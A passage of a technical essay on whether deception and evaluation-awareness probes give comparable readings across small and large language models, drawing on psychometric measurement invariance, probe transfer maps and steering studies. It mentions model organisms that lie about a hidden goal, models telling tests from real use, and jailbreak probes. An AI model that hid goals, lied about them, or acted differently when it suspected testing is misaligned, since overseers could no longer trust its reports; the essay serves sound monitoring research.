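# Does a probe measure the same construct in a small model and a large one?

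## Probes, readings and the idea of measurement invariance

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a number meant to reflect some property of the text, such as whether the model has just stated something it believes to be false. Researchers train probes on models of very different sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and it is natural to compare the results. A higher score for the large model suggests that it deceives more than the small one only if the probe measures the same thing, in the same units, in both. Psychologists, who long ago faced the same problem with questionnaires given to different groups of people, call this condition measurement invariance.

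### From activations to a reading

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from them and adds it back in. Interpretability researchers call the running vector for each token the residual stream. Activations are the values of the residual stream and the network's other intermediate quantities when it processes a given text. Larger models usually have more layers and longer vectors. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token, while the 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token.

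*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019. Researchers tested whether a classifier could recover syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activations. It often could, but Barez, Wu and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

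The best-studied kind of probe is linear. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe it as a logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token. Write h for the activation vector at that spot. The probe consists of a vector of weights w, as long as h, and one further number b. Its reading is

reading = w·h + b

where w·h means: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, passes this sum through the logistic function σ to get a probability of deception, σ(w·h + b). A reading of 0 then corresponds to a probability of one half, and a reading of 2.2 to about 0.9.

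To train such a probe, a researcher labels a set of transcripts as positive (the property is present) or negative, runs them through the model and stores the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b, but not the model, until positives get high probabilities and negatives low ones. The researcher also has to choose which layer to use and how to process the activations. The probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) use layer 20, average the activations over all response tokens except the last five, and rescale them to zero mean and unit variance before fitting. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trains one probe per layer and keeps the layer that does best in cross-validation. A simpler method needs no optimiser and sets w to the average activation of the positive cases minus the average of the negative ones.

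These decisions set the units of the reading, which matters for comparisons. A reading is a log-odds relative to one set of training examples, not an amount of deception. With thousands of activation entries and a modest number of transcripts, a linear probe can often separate its training set perfectly. When it does, nothing in the data limits the length of w, so the size of the readings depends on the penalty on large weights, which the researcher chooses.

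The labels need just as much care. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts labelled for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, and used about 153,000 of them as their full training set. To avoid establishing each model's beliefs separately, they used contextual falsehoods, where something earlier in the transcript, such as a tool's output, contradicts the statement. The label then follows from the text, so the same dataset can be used for many models. They also asked the model follow-up questions ("Did you respond truthfully?"), filled in the reply themselves, and took the reading on that reply. Taking the difference between the readings on "Yes." and "No." removes whatever the context adds to both. Different wordings of the question give several readings on one transcript, much as a questionnaire has several items.

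To flag cases using a probe's readings, researchers choose a threshold and flag every case with a reading above it. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that are flagged. They commonly set the threshold so that this rate is 1% or 2% on a sample of negative cases, then report how many positive cases they flag.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher reading than a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If two lies get readings of 3 and 1, and two honest answers get 2 and 0, the lie has the higher reading in three of the four possible pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. Adding 10 to all four readings leaves AUROC at 0.75, but a threshold of 2.5, which used to flag only one lie, now flags all four answers.

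A probe can have an excellent AUROC and still miss many positives when the false-positive rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the positive trajectories with the threshold set at a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. A small change in the threshold therefore removed two thirds of the detections. A shift in the probe's readings, as might happen on moving to another model, could have the same effect.

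A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, a dictionary of directions in activation space and reconstructs each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each direction is called a feature, and its weight on a given token is the feature's activation there. After training, researchers work out what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it. The method builds on decades of work on sparse coding and, according to Barez and colleagues, had reached models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. A feature's activation can serve as a reading just as w·h + b can, but dictionaries trained on two models have no common numbering, so researchers must match their features before comparing readings.

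### Why psychologists distrust raw comparisons

A depression questionnaire might ask about crying. If women cry more readily than equally depressed men, they will score higher on that question even when the two sexes are equally depressed on average, and a researcher who compares total scores will report a difference that comes from the question. The remedy is to check whether people with the same level of the construct (the unobserved property that the score is meant to reflect) get the same scores whichever group they belong to.

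The psychometrician William Meredith put this into a general definition in 1993. In the version that Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give, with the symbols slightly changed, a score is measurement invariant when

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

Here x is the score, η (eta) is the construct, g is the group, and F is the distribution function, which gives the probability of a score at or below each value. Under this definition, once a person's level on the construct is known, their group adds nothing to the prediction of their score. The groups can still differ on the construct itself. For example, women may be more or less depressed than men, and an invariant questionnaire would show the difference. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods, states the same requirement for single items; an item that violates it shows differential item functioning.

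Testing the definition directly would mean comparing whole distributions at every level of something nobody can observe. Psychologists therefore usually assume a simple form for the link between construct and score, the factor model:

x = τ + λη + ε

In this equation, x is one indicator, which is one of several scores taken on the same person. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected value of the indicator when the construct is at zero. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the indicator changes when the construct rises by one unit, and ε (epsilon) is noise that averages out to zero. Each indicator has its own intercept and loading. These may also differ between groups, and researchers use an invariance test to check whether they do. The construct has no natural units, so researchers have to set them, for instance by using an anchor, which is an indicator or set of cases that they assume works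 the same way in both groups. The linear form is also a convenience, and Meredith's definition does not require it.

In this model, invariance has increasingly strict levels. Configural invariance requires the same indicators to reflect the same number of constructs in the same pattern in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Scalar invariance further requires equal intercepts, so that members of either group with the same level of a construct have the same expected scores.

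Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, notes that psychologists widely regard the scalar step as essential for comparing group averages. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) reports that the English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire on how empathetic people find a piece of technology passed all three steps. The two-factor structure held in both languages, and model fit worsened only slightly when the researchers forced first the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal. Many instruments do worse. According to *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), the NEO-FFI, a well-known personality inventory, reached only configural invariance across cultural groups.

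### Models in the place of groups

Carrying these ideas over to probes requires a decision about what plays the part of what.

| In psychology | With probes |
|---|---|
| A group of people | One language model |
| A person | A case: one transcript run through one model |
| A questionnaire item | An indicator: one of several readings on that case, such as the reading after one wording of a follow-up question |
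| A trait, such as depression | A construct, such as saying something the model believes to be false |

Treating each model as a group is a choice. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on whether a language model is an individual or a population, and that they tend to decide case by case. If each model is a group, every group contains thousands of cases, enough to estimate loadings and intercepts. But one small model and one large one differ in training data and fine-tuning as well as in size, so a failure of invariance between them may not be an effect of size.

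The analogy with psychological testing is also weak on sampling. A psychologist samples people from a population that exists independently of the study, but nobody samples transcripts this way. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced their dataset exactly between falsehoods and honest statements and capped each family of transcripts at 8,000. This is sensible for training, but it means that the designers' choices determine the average level of the construct in a "group". Estimates of loadings may also change with the mixture of transcripts.

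Unlike psychologists, however, researchers working on models can run the same text through both groups. For contextual falsehoods, this comes close to holding the construct equal, provided the small model is competent enough to take in the fact being contradicted. In other cases it fails outright. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Both denied having the same hidden goal in structurally identical transcripts, but the denial was a lie for one and true for the other, so the construct differed. A probe told the two sets of activations apart with an AUROC of 99.5%.

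The probe itself is the hardest part to fit to the idea of measurement invariance. A questionnaire can keep the same wording across groups, but a probe with 4,096 weights cannot be applied to an activation vector with 8,192 entries. *Rift* (2026), a study of deception probes across model families, adds that different families use different bases (the axes along which a model represents information), so comparing their activations directly makes no sense. The usual response is to train a new probe in each model, which is like rewriting a questionnaire for each country based on that country's own answers. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues did this for 15 models in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, an online account of the work, explains that they expressed the best layer's position as a share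 of total depth so that they could compare models of different depths.

### A gap in the instrument or in the models

Suppose a transcript has a construct value of 1 in a small model, where the probe has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1. The expected reading is 1. In a large model, the same transcript gives a reading of 2. The construct value may really be 2 there, which would be a true difference between the models. But if it is still 1, an intercept of 1 or a loading of 2 alone would also give a reading of 2, and the difference would be bias in the instrument. A single reading is not enough to distinguish these explanations. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) makes the general point for human groups that where invariance fails, a gap between groups may reflect a measurement artefact as well as a difference in the trait.

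Published differences between small and large models could come from the models themselves or from how well the probes work at each size. Chaudhary and colleagues found that evaluation awareness, the internal distinction between being tested and being in real use, rises with size along a power law in models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models may well draw the distinction more sharply, but it may also be easier for a linear probe to detect in a wider residual stream, regardless of how the model treats it. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) similarly reports that grammar probes succeeded on 13.4% of 67 datasets in a model with 14 million parameters and on 94.0% in one with 14 billion. A real difference seems likely here because such a small model presumably handles grammar badly, but that reasoning relies on what is known about small models,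 not on the probe results.

Using several indicators helps distinguish a true difference between the models from a biased reading. Imagine three follow-up questions with loadings of 1, 2 and 0.5 in both models. If the construct is one unit higher in the large model, the three readings should be higher by 1, 2 and 0.5. If they are higher by 1, 2 and 1.5, the construct does not account for one unit of the third increase, and that question's intercept may differ between the models. This is a reason to examine the question but does not by itself prove it faulty, and *Differential Item Functioning* makes the same reservation about flagged items in tests for people. The method cannot distinguish a true difference from a bias that raises all the readings in proportion to their loadings, which is a real risk when all the indicators come from one probe with one w and one b. Detecting such a bias requires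 evidence from outside the probe.

### When human questionnaires meet language models

The best evidence so far on whether this happens in practice comes from a neighbouring field, in which researchers give human questionnaires to language models. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Personality questionnaires contain reversed items, so someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". The models tended to agree with both. The researchers measured this as the difference between ordinary and reversed items after rescoring, on a five-point scale. The difference averaged close to zero in about a million people, 0.6 in GPT-4 and as much as 1.5 in the other two models, although GPT-4's value was within the human range. The researchers then had the models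 answer as a variety of personas and looked for the five personality factors that appear in human data. None of the models reproduced them, which is a failure at the configural step.

The 2026 position paper gives the example of one item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 in GPT-4. With standardised scores, the square of the loading is the share of the item's variance that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explains 36% of the variance in the human sample and about 6% in GPT-4. The GPT-4 estimate is rough. It comes from 100 repeated runs of one model, and 18 of the 60 items had to be dropped because their answers never varied.

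Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the models' scores. This component seems to partly reflect how readily a model endorses statements about having inner experience, which most of the questionnaires were not designed to measure. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found strong negative correlations between 13 models' scores on tests of sexism and racism and their behaviour in tasks such as writing reference letters.

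Some results are more favourable. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) varied the personas in the prompt to validate its measurements. According to Jung and colleagues' summary, it found high reliability and validity in 8 of 18 models, though the result may depend on the personas chosen. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) presents a questionnaire written for language models. Its five factors reappeared when the researchers split the data in half, although the factor model's overall fit fell short of the usual standards. The failures therefore seem to occur mostly when an instrument is transferred from one kind of respondent to another. All of these studies concern written answers, and most compare models with people. They make it unwise to assume invariance for probes, but they do not show that probes lack it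 between a small model and a large one.

### The missing test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the configural, metric and scalar tests on a probe across models of different sizes. Such testing is also rare outside AI research. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) cites a review which found that researchers rarely investigate measurement invariance, even though textbooks call it a prerequisite.

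Some work comes close to testing whether probes are invariant across model sizes. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares the loadings of personality items, item by item, between people and language models set up to imitate them. It reports significant differences on many items, but it uses answers rather than activations. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes and other tools on activations to look for the pattern of correlations found in human questionnaires, but it does not test invariance across sizes. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) calls for invariance in tests of AI systems as part of a research programme.

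The closest proposal comes from Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about the internal mechanisms of models, last updated in May 2026. Its *Criterion M2 — Invariance* requires an instrument to measure the same construct across model sizes and families, and lists not testing for this as a common failure. To pass its test, a classifier trained on the weights of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, only has to beat chance on a slightly larger model or one from another family. A classifier could pass even if the loadings were half as large in the second model and the intercepts were very different, which would make a threshold carried over from the first model worthless.

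## What counts as the same probe in two models

To compare loadings and intercepts between a small model and a large one, researchers need a probe that counts as the same in both. Different activation widths make this difficult, but the problem remains even when the widths are equal.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B come from different companies but have the same number of layers and equally long activation vectors. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, copied a probe directly between them and got an AUROC of 0.48, about what guessing would give. The axes of an activation space are arbitrary because each model starts training from random weights, and nothing in training ties the 17th entry of one model's vector to the 17th entry of another's.

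Suppose model A stores two numbers for each case, and model B stores the same two numbers but multiplies the first by 10 and adds 5. A case with activations (2, 3) in A then has activations (25, 3) in B. A probe with weights (1, 1) gives a reading of 5 in A and 28 in B, even though both models contain the same information about the case.

### Refitted and transferred probes

One way to get "the same probe" in B is to run the same labelled transcripts through B and train a new probe with the same settings. The new probe's weights and constant b can differ from the original's, and so can its units, its zero point and even the cues it relies on. For example, a deception probe might pick up hesitant wording in a small model and a contradiction with earlier facts in a large one, and could still separate the training transcripts well in both.

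Refitting can change the ranking of cases even in the toy example, where both models have the same information. Suppose the probe uses the simple difference-of-averages recipe, and the difference is (1, 1) in A and (10, 1) in B. Two cases with activations (2, 0) and (0, 3) in A get readings of 2 and 3. In B, the same cases have activations (25, 0) and (5, 3), and the refitted probe gives them readings of 250 and 53, reversing their order. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights avoids this if the classes overlap enough for it to have a solution, because its fitted probabilities do not depend on the choice of axes. Adding a penalty makes those probabilities depend on the axes.

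The other way is to transfer the probe. The researcher keeps the weights learned in A, fits a map from B's activations to A's, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. This requires no labelled transcripts in B. The rule that turns an activation into a reading stays the same, but the map depends on the texts used to fit it, the choice of layers and the kind of map. Errors in the map affect the probe's readings, just as errors in translating a questionnaire affect its scores.

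Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, recommend refitting the probe in most cases where the labelled transcripts are still available, because it takes little work. This is sensible advice for detection, but it is less helpful for comparing readings between models, because the probe that detects best in each model may not be the one whose readings are most comparable.

### Two models with identical outputs

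A probe can transfer between two models only if some reasonably simple map connects their activation spaces. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a case where such a map must exist. Suppose two models, A and B, produce identical outputs on every input. An observer could infer the same things from either model's behaviour, so a good probe in A ought to have a counterpart in B. The models may differ in architecture and in every weight, but both compute a score for each possible next token by multiplying their final activation vector by a readout matrix.

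Write h_A(x) and h_B(x) for the final-layer activations on input x, and R_A and R_B for the readout matrices. The theorem starts from equal scores:

R_B h_B(x) = R_A h_A(x) for every input x

It also assumes that both models have the same width d, that A's activations across all inputs span all d dimensions, and that both readout matrices have rank d, so that neither readout ignores a dimension. Then there is exactly one invertible matrix G such that

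h_B(x) = G h_A(x) for every input x

To prove this, we pick d tokens whose readout vectors in A are linearly independent. The assumptions guarantee that the same tokens have independent readout vectors in B. We stack each model's vectors into a square matrix, S_A for A and S_B for B. Equal scores mean that S_B h_B(x) = S_A h_A(x), and since S_B has an inverse, h_B(x) = S_B⁻¹ S_A h_A(x). The matrix S_B⁻¹ S_A is G, and it is the same for every input. If the readout also adds a constant to each score, the relation can include a constant vector as well, which makes it affine.

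The theorem also explains why activations have no natural units. For example, in one dimension, an activation of 3 with a readout weight of 2 gives a score of 6, and so does an activation of 6 with a weight of 1. Someone who saw only the outputs could not distinguish the two models.

Lee and Kondor conclude that a sound family of probes should be stable under affine maps, meaning that after any such change of axes, the family should still contain a probe that gives every case the same reading as before. Linear probes pass because a weighted sum plus a constant is still one after the change. Among families that form a finite-dimensional linear space, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree pass (linear probes are degree one). Probes tied to particular axes fail. Lee and Kondor tested 20 random changes of axes. They converted a full quadratic probe by formula and reproduced its scores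 almost exactly, while a probe restricted to 50 terms chosen in the old axes did far worse than predicting the average in all 20.

The exact theorem requires two models to give identical scores on all inputs. Models of different sizes don't meet this condition, because large models behave differently from small ones. If their widths differ and the readout uses every dimension, they cannot meet it, since the scores of a model of width 4,096 span 4,096 dimensions and those of a model of width 8,192 span 8,192. An approximate version of the theorem tolerates some disagreement but still requires equal widths. If the score vectors differ by ε (in root mean square), some linear map links the activations with an error of at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which B's readout matrix stretches any vector. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.2. With σ = 0.01, the bound is 10,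 which may be too loose to be useful. The result also covers only the final layer, but researchers often probe middle layers, where Lee and Kondor expect that the relation may be only approximate or of another kind.

Lee and Kondor also prove a result that does not require whole activation spaces to match. Given a set of probes, some changes to an activation vector alter none of the readings. For example, a probe with weights (1, 1) gives the same reading for (2, 3) and (1, 4). Treating all vectors that give the same readings as equivalent leaves the "probe-visible quotient", which keeps only the information in the activation that affects the readings. With 11 probes, this reduces several thousand numbers to at most 11. Lee and Kondor prove that if the probes available in two models produce the same family of readings over all inputs, the two quotients are copies of one another, whatever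 the models' widths. This is of limited help in testing invariance, because the premise that both models support the same readings is much of what the test would have to establish.

It does give a practical method, which Lee and Kondor tried on 11 probes from Qwen-2.5-7B, using unlabelled texts to match the quotients. When they moved the probes to the 14-billion-parameter model of the same family, AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.955 for toxicity and from 0.974 to 0.926 for jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). On Mistral-7B, AUROC was 0.926 for toxicity but only 0.669 for jailbreaking, so here changing the model family lowered AUROC more than doubling the size did. On a model with random weights, AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63 across the five concepts tested.

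### Carrying a probe across

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain how to move a probe or steering direction between models of any width. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour, and it needs different rules from probing.

They begin by running both models on 12,800 neutral texts, made from Wikipedia sentences that have nothing to do with the concept of interest. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries, then gives a map in each direction:

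h_B ≈ M h_A + b

h_A ≈ N h_B + c

They fit N separately. It is not the inverse of M, which does not exist when the widths differ.

A steering direction is a displacement, so we map it forward from A with M alone. If A's activation moves from h_A to h_A + δ, the mapped activation moves by (M(h_A + δ) + b) − (M h_A + b) = Mδ, because the constant b cancels.

A probe is a rule for reading an activation, and to use A's rule on B's activations one has to translate those activations back into A's space:

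w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The transferred probe therefore has weights Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N (N with its rows and columns swapped). It also has an added constant, w·c.

In the toy example, N divides the first entry by 10 and c is (−0.5, 0). The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1) with a constant of −0.5. On the activations (25, 3) it gives 2.5 + 3 − 0.5 = 5, the same reading as in A. The steering direction (1, 1) instead becomes (10, 1), which would give 253 if used as a probe. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two rules in real models. Probes carried into Gemma-3-12B by the steering rule had between −10% and 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe, compared with 86% to 91% for the correct rule.

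Across three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) and two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment), transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Above-chance AUROC is AUROC minus 0.5, so if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a transferred probe that keeps 85% has an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.47, or about 0.90.

These percentages somewhat overstate how well the probes transfer, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. Sadeghi and Becker also converted the results to d′, the difference between the average readings for positives and negatives divided by the spread within each class. On that measure, the probes kept 65–79%. The twelve combinations are also not independent, because they all come from the same three models. Those models differ more in family than in size.

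The same experiments show that raw units of activation are not comparable across models. The average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so a typical deviation from the class average was about 0.1 in Llama and between 63 and 84 in Gemma. A difference of one unit is therefore very large in Llama and negligible in Gemma. The typical length of the whole activation vector was about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation would remove the most obvious differences in scale, but the unit would then depend on which transcripts the researcher ran.

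### Reading a concept and changing it

It would be convenient if successful steering could vouch for a probe: a direction that makes a model more truthful when added to its activations must surely have something to do with truthfulness. Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment is a warning against this. They built a continuous family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the covariance of activations within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w_λ points along Δμ. With a smaller λ, the formula gives less weight to directions in which cases of the same class vary a lot. That helps a probe, since such variation is noise to it.

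Probing worked best with λ near the average within-class variance, where AUROC was 0.96–0.98. It fell to 0.60–0.89 at the plain difference in means, Δμ. Steering worked best at values of λ 10 to 316 times larger, which give directions closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the direction with λ at the average within-class variance had only 21–64% of the steering effect of Δμ when both disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In Gemma, Δμ for truthfulness still steered the model, although it was nearly useless as a probe (AUROC 0.596).

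The two roles also transferred to different degrees. The transferred Δμ had 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own Δμ. In 11 of the 12 combinations, this was a smaller share than the probes kept. Sadeghi and Becker treat this only as a tendency, because the two percentages measure different things and the maps fit texts about the concepts worse than neutral texts. Much of the evidence on transfer from small models to large ones comes from steering, which is only indirect support for comparing probe readings.

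### From small models to large ones

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, state the general expectation behind this work, which is that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map for some pair of layers takes the activations of one approximately to those of the other. They argue that both models learn from one universal set of features, and that each model's activation space is a projection of the space those features span. If an input activates the same features with the same strength in both models, a linear map between their activation spaces follows.

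That last condition comes close to assuming invariance. The derivation is also exact only if the source model's projection preserves everything that the target's does, which is doubtful when the source is the smaller model. As evidence, Bello and colleagues transferred steering vectors from Gemma-2B to Gemma-9B and found that the vectors kept their effect, for example making the larger model write about dogs.

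Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, measured how much such maps lose between models of different sizes. They trained one map from the small model to the large one and another in the opposite direction, with a penalty that encouraged each to undo the other. They tested the maps by "stitching" the models together, so that text passed through the early layers of one model, a map translated the activations, and the later layers of the other model predicted the next token. The error in these predictions is called the loss. Gemma-2-2B alone has a loss of 2.52, and Gemma-2-9B alone has a loss of 2.36. Starting in the small model and finishing in the large one gave a loss of 3.28, and the opposite direction gave 2.73.

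Mapping small-model activations into the large model's space and back raised the small model's loss by less than 1%, but mapping large-model activations into the small model's space and back raised the large model's loss by 13%. The small model's narrower space cannot hold everything in the large model's space. A probe transferred from the small model to the large one detects only what the large-to-small map preserves, so it will miss any part of the large model's representation of deception that has no counterpart in the small model.

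This loss was slight for simpler properties. A probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to translated activations from Pythia-160M was about as accurate, averaged over eight classification datasets, as one trained on Pythia-160M itself. Lee and Kondor found that a sentiment probe from Pythia-70M kept over 98% of its AUROC on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. All of these models are small by current standards, and sentiment is easy to probe for.

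The largest jump in size is in *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a steering study. Vitenko built a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model check its reasoning less, then used affine maps to transfer it to Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. Steering with it cut the number of generated tokens by 30–35% on 400 mathematics questions at all four sizes tested, but Vitenko had to choose the steering strength separately for each model. Chen and colleagues' steering vectors also carried over between the two Gemma models, but they had to reset the vector's length and recompute the target value.

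### Closer alignment, worse transfer

Alpman and Altun tested whether probes transfer better when the map between two models' activation spaces is more accurate. They used 30 ordered pairs drawn from six models in four families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Their simplest map was a Procrustes rotation, which can turn the activation space but cannot stretch it unevenly. They fitted it on 600 unlabelled sentences and compared it with more flexible maps, including ridge regression and small neural networks.

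The flexible maps fit the activations better but transferred probes less well. With 20,000 sentences, ridge regression, kernel ridge regression and the neural maps explained 58–66% of the variance in held-out activations, compared with 41% for a rotation with a single scaling factor. But the rotation had the highest median AUROC for transferred probes across four tasks at every number of sentences, rising from 0.88 to 0.89.

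The explanation is that a map that minimises error on neutral text concentrates on the strongest quarter of the directions, which held about 97% of the variance, and shrinks the rest. Ridge regression compressed the weakest quarter about seven times as much as the strongest. But probes also use the weaker directions. About 40% of the squared weight in probes trained on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, lay outside the strongest quarter.

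With the rotation, probes built from the difference of class averages kept 94–99.5% of the above-chance AUROC on tasks where the label depends on the input, such as whether a prompt is harmful, although thresholds set on unrelated text raised many false alarms. The probes kept 86% on truthfulness. Alpman and Altun found that this type of probe transferred best, but Sadeghi and Becker found that it did badly in Gemma-3. This is probably because Gemma-3's difference vector lies mostly along directions that do not carry the concept, so the best method for transfer may depend on the models.

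Transfer was weaker for sycophancy, where a case counts as positive if the model itself changes its answer to agree with the user. A logistic probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62. When the user pushed against the model's answer, the same prompt was often a positive case for one model and a negative case for another. Alpman and Altun attribute almost all of the loss for difference-of-averages probes on these prompts to this mismatch. Deception raises the same difficulty, as the identical denials by two model organisms showed.

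Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred shared anchor texts, which avoids fitting a map. A probe then receives one number per anchor text, whatever the width of the model. This raised the AUROC for transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B from 0.48 to 0.94. On average, the method kept at least 85% of above-chance performance, but results varied widely. On a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, so the probe kept under 60% of its above-chance performance. Angles do not change when a space rotates or stretches evenly, but they do change under the uneven stretching that Lee and Kondor's theorem allows. In Alpman and Altun's comparison, the fitted rotation had a higher AUROC than the angle method by 0.11 to 0.19, depending on the type of probe.

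A failed transfer is hard to interpret because the map between the models may have caused the failure. Bakker and Louizos found cases where a transferred probe failed even though a probe trained on the target model detected the property well.

### Shared ranking without shared units

A successful transfer is more informative, because it would be surprising for a rule learned in one model to rank positive cases above negative ones in another if the two did not share information relevant to the label. The two models' own probes can still differ, however. On the mathematics task, the transferred probe kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC even though it was nearly perpendicular to the target model's own probe, with a cosine of about 0.13.

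Equal AUROC doesn't show that the units or the zero point agree. Suppose each reading in the large model is half the reading in the small one, plus 3. A lie with a reading of 4 in the small model has a reading of 5 in the large one, and an honest answer goes from 0 to 3. AUROC is the same in both models, but the loading has halved and the intercept has risen by 3.

The formula for a transferred probe carries A's units and constant into B, but using that constant assumes that both models have the same average level of the construct on the neutral texts used for fitting. Least squares with an intercept makes the average translated activation equal to A's average on those texts, so the average reading is the same in both models by construction. If the large model really had more of the construct on them, for instance because it suspected more often that someone was testing it, the map would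 remove that difference from the average reading.

The map can also distort the loadings. Least-squares predictions vary less than the values they predict. If an ordinary least-squares map explains 49% of the variance in the readings, the translated readings have only 0.7 times the original spread, so the construct could appear to move the reading less in the target model even if the two models were alike. A rotation avoids this shrinkage, but it preserves lengths, so the difference between vectors of length 10 in Llama and 40,000 in Gemma carries over into the readings until the researcher chooses a factor to remove it.

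## Configural invariance: whether both models contain the same thing to measure

Two models' readings are not comparable if they reflect different things, even if they have equal units and a common zero point. For example, asking men how often they shave measures something different from asking women the same question (Hayduk, 2016, *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*). Configural invariance, the first level of measurement invariance, addresses this problem.

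### One construct behind several readings

When there is more than one construct, each indicator has a loading on each of them, and many of these loadings are zero. Configural invariance holds when both groups have the same number of constructs and the same loadings are zero in both, even if the other loadings differ in size. *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats*, a study of a questionnaire on tobacco dependence, says that researchers should not treat constructs as equivalent if different items load on them in different groups.

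Suppose a researcher asks a small model and a large one whether their last answers were truthful, using four different wordings, and takes a probe's reading after each. Configural invariance requires that, in each model, a single construct account for the correlations among the four readings.

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe the usual test. The researcher fits the factor model in each group, then checks that it fits the data and that the standardised loadings are high enough, for example above 0.3 or 0.4. (These are the loadings after rescaling the construct and every indicator to a variance of one.) If one construct explains the readings, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their standardised loadings. With loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the first two readings correlate at 0.56 and the last two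 at 0.30. There are three ways to divide four readings into two pairs, and multiplying the two correlations gives the same result each time:

0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The rule holds for any four loadings, because each product contains every loading once. If the observed correlations break the rule by more than sampling error, one construct is not enough to explain them. The test needs at least four readings, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations.

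A good fit does not prove that the model is right. Hayduk notes that a one-factor model can sometimes fit data from three factors perfectly. He also criticises accepting a poor fit as close enough. In one published comparison of British and American workers, the misfit statistic was 399.6, where a correct model would give about 102, but the researchers still tested the loadings. Hayduk checked their three constructs by adding the workers' sex and age to the model. If the constructs were right, sex and age should have affected the answers only through those constructs, but the misfit grew considerably. Researchers could check a probe in the same way by adding the length or format of a transcript to the model.

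Leitgöb and colleagues stress that even when the factor model fits in both groups, the groups cannot yet be meaningfully compared, because the loadings and intercepts may still differ.

### Four ways to fail

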